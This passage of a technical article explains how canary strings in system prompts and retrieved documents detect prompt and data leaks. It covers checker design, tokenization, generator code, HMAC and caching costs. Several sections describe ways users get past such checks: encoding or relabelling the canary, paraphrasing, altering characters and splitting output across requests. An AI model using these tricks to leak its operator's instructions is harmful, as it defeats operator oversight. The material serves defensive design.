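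Xie and colleagues see no significant difference between putting the canary at the start of a sentence and putting it at the end. They chose the start because a canary at the end lets the whole sentence out before the checker can react. For the bank, this is a reason against putting the string at the end of a rule, even if a familiar opening makes the model more likely to go on to output the string. This reason doesn't apply if the bank holds back the whole reply until the checker has searched it.

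The table is slightly inconsistent with the evasion tests. It gives 98.2 per cent for ordinary extraction with canaries at the start of sentences, supposedly using the full CanaryRAG system, but the evasion tests give 99.2 per cent for the full system and 98.2 per cent without the second run. The difference is too small to affect the choice of position.

### A canary that must appear in every reply

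An operator can also reverse the usual check on the main reply by instructing the model to include a canary every time and treating its absence as the signal. Vigil's second mode does this to detect goal hijacking, in which a user diverts the model from the operator's task. A model that follows the user's instructions instead of the operator's may also omit the canary.

*DataSentinel* (2025) uses the same principle to check incoming text, such as a web page or an email, for hidden instructions. It gives the text to a separate model, with instructions to repeat a random key (seven characters long in the experiments) and ignore everything else. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead, so DataSentinel flags the text. CanaryRAG's second run works similarly but tests the user's request.

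Vigil's second mode can miss prompt leaks because it detects when a model stops following the operator's instructions, and a model can leak its prompt while still following the instruction to add the canary. If a customer asks for the rules, the model may copy them and then add the canary as usual, so the check won't flag the leak. Gakh and Bahsi tested only Vigil's leak mode, so their experiment doesn't show how often the second mode works.

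The model can also leave the canary out of a harmless reply. If it does so once in a thousand replies, a million replies will produce 1,000 false alarms. This is probably more common in replies that reach their length limit or must follow a strict format for another program to read.

The canary's position in the reply also causes problems. If the model writes it first, the check passes before the rest of the reply exists. If the model writes it last, the user may have read the whole reply before the checker detects that it is missing. In both cases, the software has to remove the canary before showing the reply, or every user will see a meaningless code and learn what the checker looks for. CanaryRAG and DataSentinel avoid these problems because they require the canary in a separate run.

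An operator using both of Vigil's modes needs two different strings, one that must never appear in a reply and one that must appear in every reply. The developer has to interpret the check differently for each string, because Vigil's function returns "true" whenever it finds a canary. That result means a leak for the first string and a healthy reply for the second.

### Does a paraphrase defeat the thief's purpose?

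A paraphrase can drop random canaries even when the model isn't told to leave them out. Xie and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a thief who wants to copy a document store needs the exact text. A summary permanently loses details, structure and order. The thief also can't tell which parts of a summary come from the documents and which the model made up. In their view, a paraphrase is mainly useful at the start of an attack, to find out what the store is about.

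*RAGLeak* (2026), which presents another attack on RAG systems, describes a similar trade-off. A paraphrase overlaps less with the documents than a verbatim copy does, so it is harder to detect by comparison, but it may omit or change important details.

The argument is convincing for a novel or a technical manual, where the value is in the exact wording, but weaker when the thief wants to run a competing service. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to ordinary-looking questions and built a substitute RAG system from them. None of the questions asked for a verbatim copy, yet the substitute performed nearly as well as the original on question-answering tasks. Xie and colleagues excluded this work from their tests because the extracted text was much less faithful to the documents, but a competing service doesn't need faithful text if its answers are good.

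CanaryRAG would probably miss this kind of extraction. An ordinary question doesn't stop the second model from reproducing the canaries, so both runs would look normal. The recovery figures wouldn't include a well-paraphrased leak either, because a passage counts as recovered only if the reply shares much of its wording. Xie and colleagues included paraphrasing among the disguises in their evasion tests, but they report one figure for all disguises together, and the figure for paraphrasing alone may be lower.

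The argument is weakest for a system prompt. The bank's prompt has about 500 words, and most of what an outsider might want from it, such as the transfer limits and the cases that go to an employee, can be summarized in a few sentences with very little loss.

Invented details are also less of an obstacle for someone who steals a prompt. They can give a summary of the bank's rules to another model and see whether the resulting assistant behaves like the bank's, whereas a summary of 500 passages is hard to check without the originals.

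## How should the output be searched for the canary?

The simplest checker is a single line of code that tests whether the exact canary occurs anywhere in the model's output. The Python package pytector uses only this test to find canaries. Exact matching also works for many canaries at once. If they all have sixteen characters, the checker can keep them in a table and look up every run of sixteen characters in the output, which takes about as long for 100,000 canaries as for a hundred.

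An exact search misses the canary if the output changes it at all. In *What my leak scanner catches*, 이령 describes an informal test of a checker that ignores letter case but otherwise needs an exact match. The checker found the canary as planted, with different capitalisation, and in the middle of a sentence. It missed every encoded, reversed or shortened version, and it also missed the canary when a single invisible character was inserted into the string. A better checker adds steps to undo the more likely changes.

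### Normalisation

The first addition is to convert the reply and the canary to the same standard form before comparing them. The checker lowercases all letters and deletes everything except letters and digits, which removes spaces, hyphens, line breaks and invisible characters. It also applies NFKC, a standard conversion that replaces Unicode variants, such as full-width or mathematical bold letters, with plain ones. NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic look-alikes, so the checker needs a separate table for those.

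Ignoring case doesn't reduce the entropy of the bank's canaries, because they contain only capitals and digits. pytector's canaries mix capitals and lowercase letters, so ignoring case removes one bit per letter, or about 13 of the 95 bits in a sixteen-character string.

Deleting spaces joins unrelated text. For example, a table of account balances becomes one long row of digits. This is very unlikely to create a false match if the canary is random. A million replies of 2,000 characters contain at most 2 billion places where a match could start. If the checker searches each reply for one 16-character hexadecimal canary, the chance of any coincidental match is about one in 10 billion.

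### Decoding

Normalisation can't recover a canary that the model has encoded. The checker therefore also decodes the reply in a few common ways and searches each result. The table shows what can happen to the bank's canary, K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN:

| Output | Step that recovers the canary |
|---|---|
| k7qmx2vd9rhtw4pn | Ignore case |
| K-7-Q-M-X-2-V-D-9-R-H-T-W-4-P-N | Delete punctuation |
| NP4WTHR9DV2XMQ7K | Reverse the text |
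| X7DZK2IQ9EUGJ4CA | Undo ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet |
| 4b37514d58325644395248545734504e | Decode hexadecimal character codes |
| SzdRTVgyVkQ5UkhUVzRQTg== | Decode base64 |

Base64 is a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns every three characters into four, so the canary's encoding depends on where it falls within these groups of three. If the model encodes a space and then the canary, the output begins "IEs3UU1Y" instead of "SzdRTVgy". Searching for one encoded version therefore isn't enough, and it is easier to decode any long run of base64 characters and search the result. The checker has to decode the text before converting the reply to lower case, because base64 is case-sensitive.

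These steps matter most when the canary looks harmless. In 이령's test, a model refused to encode "your secret token" in base64 but encoded the same string when it was called a "document ID". The post omits the model's name and the number of attempts, but the result suggests that a neutral label such as "Prompt ID", which avoids drawing attention to the canary, may also make a model more likely to encode it.

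No list of decodings can be complete, because users can combine known encodings or invent their own. Six encodings already allow up to 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sequences of one to three steps, and a user could also have the model replace each character with the name of a fruit. A reasonable search covers the half-dozen encodings that people know by name and leaves the rest to a test like CanaryRAG's second run.

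### Accepting damaged copies

A checker can also accept a string that differs from the canary in a few places. This makes false alarms more likely because many strings now count as a match. For a hexadecimal canary of L characters, each wrong character can have 15 other values, so with up to two wrong characters the number of accepted strings is

accepted strings = 1 + 15L + 225 × L(L − 1) ÷ 2

A 16-character canary has 27,241 accepted strings. Since log₂ 27,241 is about 15, the tolerance costs 15 of the canary's 64 bits. The last column applies this to the coding assistant with 100,000 live canaries and a million hashes a day:

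| Canary | Bits, exact match | Bits, one wrong character | Bits, two wrong characters | Chance matches a day, two wrong characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 32 | 25 | 19 | 4.9 million |
| 16 characters | 64 | 56 | 49 | 0.004 |
| 32 characters | 128 | 119 | 111 | 3 × 10⁻²² |

Eight characters are far too few for a search that allows two errors. Even if the checker looked only for the session's own canary, it would raise about 49 false alarms a day, compared with one every four months under exact matching. Longer canaries work well with this tolerance because the number of bits it removes grows slowly with length, while each added character contributes four bits. A 20-character canary with two errors allowed is about as strong as a 16-character one with none.

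Missing characters need separate treatment because each one moves everything after it one place to the left, so a position-by-position comparison fails. Accepting one missing character weakens a 16-character canary by about eight bits, four for the lost character and four because it could be missing from any of the 16 positions.

Comparing every piece of a reply with 100,000 canaries would be slow. The checker can instead split each canary into three parts, store the parts in a table, and look up pieces of the reply there. Two wrong characters can damage at most two parts, so at least one stays intact, and only canaries with a part that matches the reply need a full comparison.

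Current models copy random strings so reliably that the search rarely needs to tolerate up to two wrong characters in plain text. The tolerance is more useful with small models and in web searches, where a person may have retyped the canary from a screen. It also helps with base64, because one wrong base64 character changes at most two characters of the decoded text. A user who knows the limit can evade the search by asking the model to change three characters.

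Sometimes only part of the canary appears in the output. The documentation of pytest-wardenbot, a tool for testing chatbots, suggests searching for the canary's prefix. But if all canaries share a prefix such as "CANARY-", a match doesn't show which session leaked. It is better to count any eight consecutive characters of the session's own random string as a match. For a 16-character canary, this leaves about 29 bits, and the coding assistant would have a false alarm roughly every two weeks.

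### Replies sent piece by piece

When the software sends a reply while the model is still writing, one piece might end in K7QMX2VD and the next begin with 9RHTW4PN. Searching each piece separately would miss the canary. For a 16-character canary, the checker can proceed as follows:

1. Add the new piece to the text it is holding back, and search all of it.
2. If the canary is there, stop the reply and discard the held text.
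3. If not, release everything except the last 15 characters, which could still be the start of a canary.
4. When the reply ends, release the rest.

The Rust library *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, whose source code is on Docs.rs, uses a very similar procedure to end a reply at a chosen phrase. It searches for all the phrases in one pass with the Aho-Corasick algorithm and holds back as many bytes as the longest phrase contains. When it finds a phrase, it can still release the held text before it. In a leak, that text is more of the prompt, so a developer who uses the library for canaries should prevent its release.

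CanaryRAG processes the output in larger stretches, each at least as long as the longest canary, so a canary can't span more than two. Xie and colleagues' formula starts searching at the second stretch, so a reply that fits in the first needs a separate search.

Holding back 15 characters delays the output by only about four model tokens, since OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is roughly four English characters. The checker has to count the 15 characters after normalisation, because otherwise a canary with a hyphen after every letter would be too long to fit in the held text. It also has to hold a long run of base64 until the run ends, which may briefly delay links and code.

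Developers who use a ready-made tool should check its defaults. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for checking a model's inputs and outputs, examines a streamed reply 200 model tokens at a time and carries over 50 from one chunk to the next. That overlap is enough for any canary of normal length. But according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the user receives each chunk before the check runs unless the developer changes a setting, so the check can't stop the chunk that contains the canary.

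### Characters or model tokens?

CanaryRAG's formula converts the canary into a sequence of model tokens and looks for the same sequence in the reply. This can miss an intact canary, because the same characters can produce different model tokens depending on the surrounding text.

The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows how this happens. It first cuts the text into pieces by a rule that appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*. A run of letters forms one piece, together with a space or punctuation mark directly before it, and digits form groups of up to three. On its own, the bank's canary becomes

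K · 7 · QMX · 2 · VD · 9 · RHTW · 4 · PN

and the tokenizer may then split the longer pieces further. Each model token has a number. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, explains that a single printable character has its ASCII code minus 33, so K is number 42. After a space, however, the first piece is the space and the K together, which has a different number. A checker looking for a sequence that starts with 42 won't find the canary in "Prompt ID: K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN", even though every character is there.

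*Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that a word between spaces always gets the same standard split into tokens. The checker could store that split and the one for the start of a line, but a canary can also appear in a link, in brackets or after a quotation mark, where it may be split differently.

The model doesn't have to follow the standard split either. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as H and AVING, while the tokenizer splits it into HAV and ING. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes "the" as token 1169, but 83 258 (t, he) and 400 68 (th, e) produce the same word. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with length. A 16-character string can be cut in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, although the tokenizer won't have a token for every piece.

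Such differences seem to be uncommon. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* reports that converting model tokens to text and back usually, but not always, gives the same tokens. This may be why CanaryRAG still caught nearly all ordinary attacks. But searching the decoded text avoids even these rare misses, so there is little reason to accept them.

A text search also keeps working when the tokenizer changes. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* reports such a change with Claude Opus 4.7. The only complication is that some characters span several model tokens, though plain letters and digits do not. Hugging Face's *Decoders* describes a decoder that waits until such a character is complete before passing it on.

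### Where to look

The checker should search everything that leaves the operator's control, not only the visible reply. If the assistant can use tools, the model might put the prompt into an email, a web request or a file. It might also write a link with the canary in the address. Many chat pages load image links automatically, which would send the canary to someone else's server before the user clicks anything.

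grith's *Canary detection*, the documentation of a security tool for AI agents, gives this example of an outgoing request:

`https://collector.example.net/u?k=grith-canary-7f3a9c21`

grith searches web addresses, network destinations, command lines and the arguments of tool calls, and blocks the action if it finds a canary. For files, it searches only the name and location, not the contents. An earlier version of grith's *Canary detection*, from May 2026, listed file contents and all outgoing network data as well, so an operator relying on such a tool should test each channel with a planted string.

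Each channel needs some preparation before the search. Tool-call arguments usually arrive as JSON, a text format in which `\u004b` can stand for K, so the checker should search the decoded values that the tool will receive. It also has to extract the text from a Word file, which is a compressed archive, and search network traffic before it is encrypted. Even then, a model that sends one character per request can get past a checker that examines each request separately.

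Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The checker should search this text if the user can see it. If it stays on the operator's servers, a canary there isn't a leak, and searching it could cause false alarms whenever the model repeats its instructions there.

### Formatting and web pages

Formatting can break up a canary in the text the checker receives while leaving it intact on the screen. If a user asks for part of the code in bold, the reply might contain

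`K7QM<b>X2VD</b>9RHTW4PN`

and the chat page will show K7QM**X2VD**9RHTW4PN. Deleting the punctuation doesn't help, because the letter b from each tag remains. The checker has to remove the whole tags and search the visible text.

The search also has to cover the original reply, since some text, such as a canary inside Rebuff's comment marks, is never displayed. A browser normally displays Vigil's marks, and the canary between them, as ordinary text, but a chat page that cleans up replies may remove or alter them. For the same reason, an operator who searches the web for leaked prompts should check each page's source code as well as its visible text.

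### When the user typed the canary first

If a customer asks "What does K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN mean?", the model will probably repeat the string in its answer, and a checker that searches only the replies will report a leak. The checker should therefore search the user's messages in the same way as the replies and label the alarm an echo if the user typed the canary first.

Ignoring echoes completely would let a user avoid detection by pasting the canary into a message and then asking for the rest of the prompt. The user must also have got the canary from somewhere, perhaps an earlier reply that disguised it. When a user pastes the canary, the bank's software can give the session a new one before the model answers. If the new canary appears in the reply, the model must have copied it from the prompt, because the user can't have typed it.

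The model can also echo a canary from other text in its context. After a leak, the canary remains in the conversation, and the model may repeat it several times. A search tool may also retrieve a web page that quotes an old leak. The checker should search tool results before they enter the context, so it can identify a canary that came from outside.

If the bank's checker looks for every live canary, it also has to identify whose canary it found. The monitoring tool in *Canary Token Injection* raises an alert only when the canary belongs to another user or session, and it still delivers the reply in case the alert is false. The tool catches data that crosses from one customer to another, but it misses a customer who extracts the prompt of their own session, which is the leak the bank is most likely to face. The bank's checker should report both cases and record which one occurred.

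## How is a generator built that meets these demands?

A generator has to draw strings nobody can guess, put them where the model is likely to copy them, and record them for the checker. This takes about a dozen lines of code. The version below is for the bank, whose prompt has 20 rules of about 150 characters each. It gives every session five different canaries.

```
function protect(template, session):
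    rules = copy(template)                     # leave the stored prompt unchanged
    for each group of 4 consecutive rules:     # 20 rules, so 5 canaries
        rule = the transfer limit, if it is in this group;
               otherwise secure_choice(group)  # hard to predict
        repeat
            raw  = secure_random_bytes(10)     # 80 bits
            code = base32(raw)                 # 16 letters and digits
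        until suitable(code)
        label = secure_choice("rule set", "version", "section", "policy")
        rule.text = "Under " + label + " " + code + ", " + rule.text
        save(code, session, rule.number, now)  # before the model runs
    return join(rules)

function suitable(code):
    return no 4-character sequence occurs twice in code
       and code has no run of 6 or more digits
```

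The function works on a copy of the template, because otherwise each session's canaries would accumulate in the stored prompt. It then marks one rule in every group of four, choosing at random except for the transfer limit. The random choice keeps customers from learning which rules have canaries but makes the spacing less even. At worst, a customer could extract about 1,100 characters without a complete canary, compared with 530 if the spacing were regular.

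The ten bytes have to come from a cryptographic generator, such as Python's `secrets` module. They give 80 bits, which is enough even for the bank's archive. At a million sessions a day, the bank issues 1.8 billion codes a year, and the expected number of identical pairs among them is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the checker accepts up to two wrong characters, 63 of the 80 bits remain.

The `suitable` function rejects strings that contain a repeated sequence or a long run of digits. When a sequence repeats, a model reproducing the string can continue from the wrong occurrence. A privacy filter may mistake a long run of digits for a phone or account number and delete it. The two tests reject fewer than one string in a hundred, which reduces the entropy by about 0.01 bits.

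The code stands at the start of the rule so that the checker finds it before the model outputs the rest of the rule. The label varies so that users can't tell the model to omit a fixed one. Four labels are only a start, since anyone who has seen them can ask for the rules without the "Under" clauses. Nobody seems to have tested this wording on a model.

Finally, the function saves each code in durable storage before the model receives the prompt. A canary is useless if it never reaches the checker, which can easily happen. In the security tool grith, for example, the command for adding a canary writes it to the memory of a process that exits immediately, so the running checker never receives it. Users have to put the canary in a configuration file instead.

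### Choosing an alphabet

An encoding turns the random bytes into characters that a model can write. Larger alphabets give shorter strings, but they rely on character differences that software often erases.

| Alphabet | Bits per character | Length for 128 bits | Case matters | What can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 4 | 32 characters | No | Very little |
| Base32 | 5 | 26 characters | No | Very little |
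| Letters and digits | 5.95 | 22 characters | Yes | Changes of case |
| URL-safe base64 | 6 | 22 characters | Yes | Changes of case, Markdown, line breaks |
| List of 7,776 words | About 1.6 | 10 words, about 80 characters | No | Translation, spelling correction |

URL-safe base64 uses uppercase and lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. About half of all 22-character strings contain at least one hyphen or underscore. Markdown, the notation many models use to format their replies, can treat a pair of underscores as markup for italics and remove them from the displayed text. Some other programs turn two hyphens into a dash. The checker can avoid these problems by ignoring punctuation and case, but this removes most of base64's advantage over base32. Ignoring case alone reduces base64 to about 5.2 bits per character, so 128 bits would take 25 characters instead of 22.

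The bank uses a variety of base32 with the ten digits and all capitals except I, L, O and U. The first three look too much like 1 and 0, which matters when someone retypes a canary from a screenshot. Leaving out U prevents some accidental rude words. Each character stands for five bits, so ten bytes fill exactly sixteen characters. Suppose that the generator draws these bytes, written in hexadecimal:

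99 ef 4e 8b 6d 4e 23 ae 12 d5

The first two bytes are 10011001 11101111 in binary. The first five bits, 10011, make 19, which is K in this alphabet, and the next five, 00111, make 7. Continuing in the same way gives K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN. The bank's prompt then contains a rule such as "Under rule set K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN, transfers above the daily limit go to an employee."

Hexadecimal would also work. It needs 20 characters to encode the same 80 bits, and it suits a coding assistant whose prompt already contains many hashes.

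A label such as `TOKEN=` can trigger a filter even if the canary string itself doesn't. Grafana Labs' *PII and secrets redaction* describes a program that looks for assignments such as `TOKEN=` and `SECRET=` in system prompts and tool results and removes the values from exported records. Grafana Labs also offers filters that run before each model call. If one of these mistakes the canary for a real credential, the canary never reaches the model and can't appear in a leak. An operator who plants fake credentials therefore has to exempt them from these filters.

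### A stored table or a secret key?

When the bank finds a canary, it can identify the session that received it by looking it up in the table of random strings from the generator above. At 30 bytes per entry, a million sessions a day would add about 150 megabytes, so storage is hardly a problem.

The alternative is to calculate each canary from the session number and a secret key. The usual method is HMAC, which mixes the key into a hash function H, such as SHA-256:

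HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the message, in this case the session number and the rule number. K is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes. The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, each repeated 64 times. The sign ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Without the key, nobody can feasibly calculate the next canary, however many earlier ones they have collected.

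A worked example can use the values from a standard HMAC test, which lets developers check their own code against it:

1. The key is `Jefe` and the message is `what do ya want for nothing?`
2. HMAC with SHA-256 gives 5bdcc146bf60754e6a042426089575c75a003f089d2739839dec58b964ec3843.
3. The first ten bytes are 5bdcc146bf60754e6a04.
4. In the bank's alphabet, these bytes become BFEC2HNZC1TMWTG4.

A real key would be 32 random bytes, and a real message might be `prompt-canary|48213|7|0`, for rule 7 in session 48,213. Without the separators, rule 3 in session 12 and rule 23 in session 1 would both give 123, and therefore the same canary. The last number counts attempts, so if the `suitable` function rejects the first string, the generator tries again with 1 in place of 0.

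Deriving canaries helps a service that runs on many servers, because any server with the key can recalculate a session's canaries without querying a database. Deriving them also avoids the duplicates that a copied program's random number generator can produce, provided that the session numbers are unique.

Tracing a canary found on a website takes more work, because the string doesn't show which session number to try. After a year, the bank would have to recalculate up to 1.8 billion canaries. On a machine that calculates a million a second, this takes half an hour, which is acceptable for a rare investigation. The bank could avoid the search by putting the session number in front of the derived part. Six base32 characters are enough for a billion sessions, but they lengthen each canary to 22 characters and don't make it harder to guess.

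A stolen key does more damage than a stolen table because a thief can use it to calculate every canary, including future ones. The table contains only the canaries issued so far, and the bank can replace those still in use. A thief with the key could suppress canaries, cause false alarms, or publish the bank's rules with a canary that points to an innocent customer.

The bank should number its keys and record which one each session used, so that it can replace a key when needed. After a replacement, new sessions use the new key, while conversations in progress can keep their canaries until they end. If someone has stolen the old key, the software should instead replace those canaries at the next request. The bank should keep an offline copy of the old key to trace old leaks. After a theft, however, a match no longer reliably identifies the customer, because the thief could have produced the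 same string.

Raz and colleagues, who mark documents so that AI services can recognise them, support both HMAC and digital signatures. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, because both take the same key. To check a signature, the AI service needs only a public key, which can't create new marks. The bank does its own checking, so it gains little from signatures, and the Ed25519 signatures that Raz and colleagues use would each take 103 base32 characters.

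The stored table is simpler for the bank, which already keeps a record of each session. In its long-term archive, the bank can store a hash of each canary instead of the canary itself, to prevent a thief who copies the archive from reading the canaries. To look up a string found on a website, the bank hashes the string and searches the archive for the result. This finds only exact copies, because a single wrong character changes the whole hash. The checker still needs the live canaries in readable form to accept damaged copies.

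### What a checksum adds

A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from the rest of the code, so that most copying errors and made-up codes fail the calculation. In 2021, GitHub added one to the credentials that programs use to log in to its service. The old credentials were 40 hexadecimal characters and looked exactly like the hashes in software projects, which made leaked ones hard to find. The new ones consist of

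- a prefix, such as `ghp_` for a personal credential
- 30 random letters and digits, with about 178 bits
- a six-character checksum calculated with CRC32, a standard method for detecting errors.

GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce false alarms in its searches for leaked credentials to 0.5 per cent. The checksum filters out nearly all the rest without a database lookup, since a random string has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. The checksum needs six characters because five letters and digits have only 916 million combinations, too few to represent all 4.3 billion possible values. The package registry npm adopted the same format later that year, which increased the randomness of its credentials from 128 to 178 bits, according to GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format* (2021).

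The bank's checker doesn't need a checksum, because it already has the exact strings. A checksum would be useful if an outside company searched the web for leaks, since the bank could describe the format without handing over its canaries. But the search would have to treat a failed checksum as a possible copying error, because otherwise a single mistyped character would make it discard a real leak.

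A CRC32 checksum also doesn't show who made the string. The source code of keyhog-scanner, a program that looks for leaked credentials, calculates GitHub's checksum from the 30 random characters alone, so anyone can produce a string that passes. Making a valid canary with HMAC requires a secret key.

GitHub can safely use a fixed prefix in its credentials because they don't work without it, but in a prompt such a prefix would make the canary easy to leave out. A prefix can also cause false matches if the checker tolerates errors. The *AgentFairBench* marker, AGENTFAIRBENCH-CANARY-2f9c1a, has 28 characters, and the project's check accepts up to about four wrong ones. Only the last six are random, so a string with the right prefix would pass with just two of those six correct. A tolerant checker should therefore compare only the random part.

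### One canary for everyone, or one each?

The bank could use the same canaries in every conversation, or change them for each customer, session or request. Changing them helps trace leaked text that turns up outside the conversation, and limits what a user can do with a canary they have learned. It isn't needed to trace a canary the checker finds in a reply, because the conversation being searched is already known.

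| One set per | Text found elsewhere leads to | A user who learns it can use it in | Cost of the prompt for 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A version of the prompt | Everyone's conversations, until it changes | $375 |
| Customer | A customer | That customer's later sessions | Up to $806 |
| Session | A conversation | The rest of that conversation | $806 |
| Request | A single reply | No later request | $3,750 |

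The costs assume ten requests per session, a prompt of 750 model tokens, and the prices for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. They differ because a provider can cache the processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it for later requests, at a tenth of the normal price for this model. The text has to be identical, and according to Cloudflare's *Prompt caching*, one different model token invalidates the cache from that point on.

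The table assumes that the canary is near the start of the prompt. If the canary never changes, nearly every request can reuse the saved work, at $0.50 per million model tokens. If it changes with each session, the first request has to save the prompt again, at $6.25 per million. The other nine can reuse it if they follow within five minutes of each other, which is how long Anthropic keeps the work by default. If the canary changes with each request, the model has to process the whole prompt ten times at the full price of $5 per million. It also has to process the conversation again, because that comes after the system prompt. By the tenth request, the conversation may be several times as long as the rules.

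The bank can afford a separate set of canaries for each session. The extra $431 is small next to the cost of the replies, which is $12,500 per million if each has 500 model tokens. But if the prompt were 20,000 model tokens long, session canaries near the start would add $11,500 for every 100,000 sessions.

Such an operator can put fixed canaries in the shared part of the prompt and session canaries in the last 2,000 model tokens, which reduces the extra cost to about $1,150. The checker still finds leaks from the shared part, but if that part appears on a website, the fixed canaries identify only which version of the prompt leaked. The operator should therefore put the most valuable rules near the end, where the session canaries are.

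Saving the shared part usually takes an explicit setting. Anthropic's automatic mode saves the text up to the last suitable block of the request, which is often the one that changes. An operator then pays to save every prompt but never reuses one. OpenAI's documentation describes a similar problem for GPT-5.6 and later models. With both providers, the developer should mark the end of the shared part, just before the first canary that varies.

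Short prompts may not qualify for caching. The minimum is 1,024 model tokens for GPT-5.6 and later, 512 for Claude Opus 5, and 4,096 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models. The bank's rules alone are too short to meet OpenAI's or Google's minimum, so changing the canaries costs nothing extra with those providers until the conversation has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic place tool definitions before the system prompt, so other sessions can still reuse the cached definitions if they are long enough.

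Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's models put one kind of instruction after the conversation. A changing canary could go there without disturbing the saved text, though OpenAI charges full price for the instruction each time. The canary would then be far from the rules it guards, so a user who asks for the first part of the prompt would get the rules without it.

Some operators reduce the overhead by marking only a sample of requests. One configuration suggested in *Canary Token Injection* marks 10 per cent of requests in normal operation. That may be enough to detect a fault that repeatedly mixes up customers' data, but it would miss nine out of ten isolated prompt leaks.

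### Replacing canaries and keeping them private

A session canary normally expires with the session, but the bank should replace it earlier if it appears in a reply. Replacing it takes no more work than saving the prompt again. Canaries in a shared prompt don't expire on their own, so the operator should change them with each new version of the prompt and after every alarm.

The checker must keep searching for a canary after it has been removed from the prompt. When a user replaces a canary in grith, the new value takes over the old label and anything that leaked earlier stops matching, so the operator can no longer recognise an old prompt on a website. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* recommends replacing a canary immediately after it sets off an alarm and keeping the old one for the investigation.

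How long to keep the records depends on how long a leaked prompt would matter. *Canary Token Injection* sets a default of 30 days and suggests 90 or more for investigations. Privacy is another reason to delete the records, because they link canaries to customers. The bank could remove the session number after 90 days and keep the canary and the prompt version. It would still recognise its own rules in a leak but could no longer trace them to a customer.

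Live canaries also end up in logs, because many applications record the full prompt of every request. Error reports and monitoring services may receive copies too. Anyone who can read these records can learn the canaries, so the software should replace each one with a reference such as "canary 3, session 48213" before it writes the log. An investigator can still use the reference to find the right entry in the protected table.

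Tests need their own canaries. pytest-wardenbot's *Plant a canary token to detect system-prompt leaks* creates a new canary for each test run and recommends treating a leaked canary like a leaked password, since it may have reached logs or training data. A developer who copies a live prompt into a test file exposes its canaries to everyone with access to the code. The file should contain only the template, and the test should call the generator and save the new canaries in a separate table from the live ones. Searches of the live canaries then return no test strings, and publishing the code doesn't reveal any canary in use.

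### How the tools' defaults compare

Most ready-made generators draw a reasonable random string. They differ more in what they put around it and where.

| Generator | Random part | Entropy | Position | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | 8 hexadecimal characters | 32 bits | Before the prompt | HTML comment marks |
| Vigil | 16 hexadecimal characters | 64 bits | Before the prompt | Marks that resemble a comment |
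| pytector | 16 letters and digits | 95 bits | After the prompt | An order never to repeat it |
| grith | 48 hexadecimal characters | Up to 192 bits | Chosen by the operator | Chosen by the operator |
| The bank's generator | 16 base32 characters, five times | 80 bits each | In five of 20 rules | Part of the rule |

Placing the canary at the front, as Rebuff and Vigil do, failed in Gakh and Bahsi's experiments. It is also the worst position for caching if the string changes, because none of the system prompt after it can be reused from the cache.

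pytector does better on randomness and caching, but its wording works against the check. It adds a line headed "[SECURITY]" that calls the canary confidential and orders the model never to repeat, disclose or mention it. A model that follows this order while copying the rest of the prompt produces exactly the kind of leak that the checker can't find. pytest-wardenbot's example has the same flaw, since it also forbids the model to reveal the canary. Such an order makes sense for testing whether a model can keep a secret. For detecting leaked instructions, a developer should leave it out.

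pytector and pytest-wardenbot also begin every canary with a fixed prefix, `CANARY-` and `WBCANARY-`, to make it easy to find in logs. Canari, which plants fake credentials, uses `sk_test_CANARI_abcd1234` in its documentation. A string with the tool's name in it makes poor bait, because an attacker who reads it can tell what it is for.

The bank's canaries have less entropy than pytector's or grith's, but five short ones cover more of the prompt. They also take more work, because someone has to write rules that still read naturally after "Under rule set K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN". For a prompt with no separate rules, a developer could get some of the same benefit by generating the string with pytector and writing the surrounding sentence by hand.

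## What do an alarm and a silence prove?

Canaries can raise false alarms, although the pytest-wardenbot documentation describes a canary in a reply as "direct evidence of system-prompt disclosure" with "no false positives". In tests by Xie and colleagues, CanaryRAG flagged 0.08 to 0.15 per cent of harmless questions, although some of those alarms may have come from its second run, which looks for missing canaries. In an experiment by Gakh and Bahsi, a canary with an explanatory line flagged between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of harmless prompts.

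### Harmless causes of a match

A canary can appear in a reply for several reasons besides a leak worth investigating:

- The user typed it, and the model repeated it.
- A customer asked for a reference number or a random code, and the model offered the canary.
- The model told a customer which "rule set" applies to a transfer. This reveals a few hidden words, but nothing of value.
- The string came from a web page that quotes an old leak, or the model learned it in training.
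- A developer ran a test on the live system.
- The model produced the same characters by chance.

A long, random canary makes the probability of a chance match negligible, but it doesn't rule out other explanations for a match. Canaries that look like ordinary text are more likely to match by chance. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) gave different scrapers different canaries and then looked for them in chatbots' answers. Each canary had at least a thousand possible values, so a chatbot that invented a detail had about a one in a thousand chance of matching. The paper puts the chance of two matches at about one in a million, which assumes that the matches are independent. It also warns that a chatbot might describe a real entity with a similar name, in which case the odds for random guessing don't apply.

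### What an alarm leaves open

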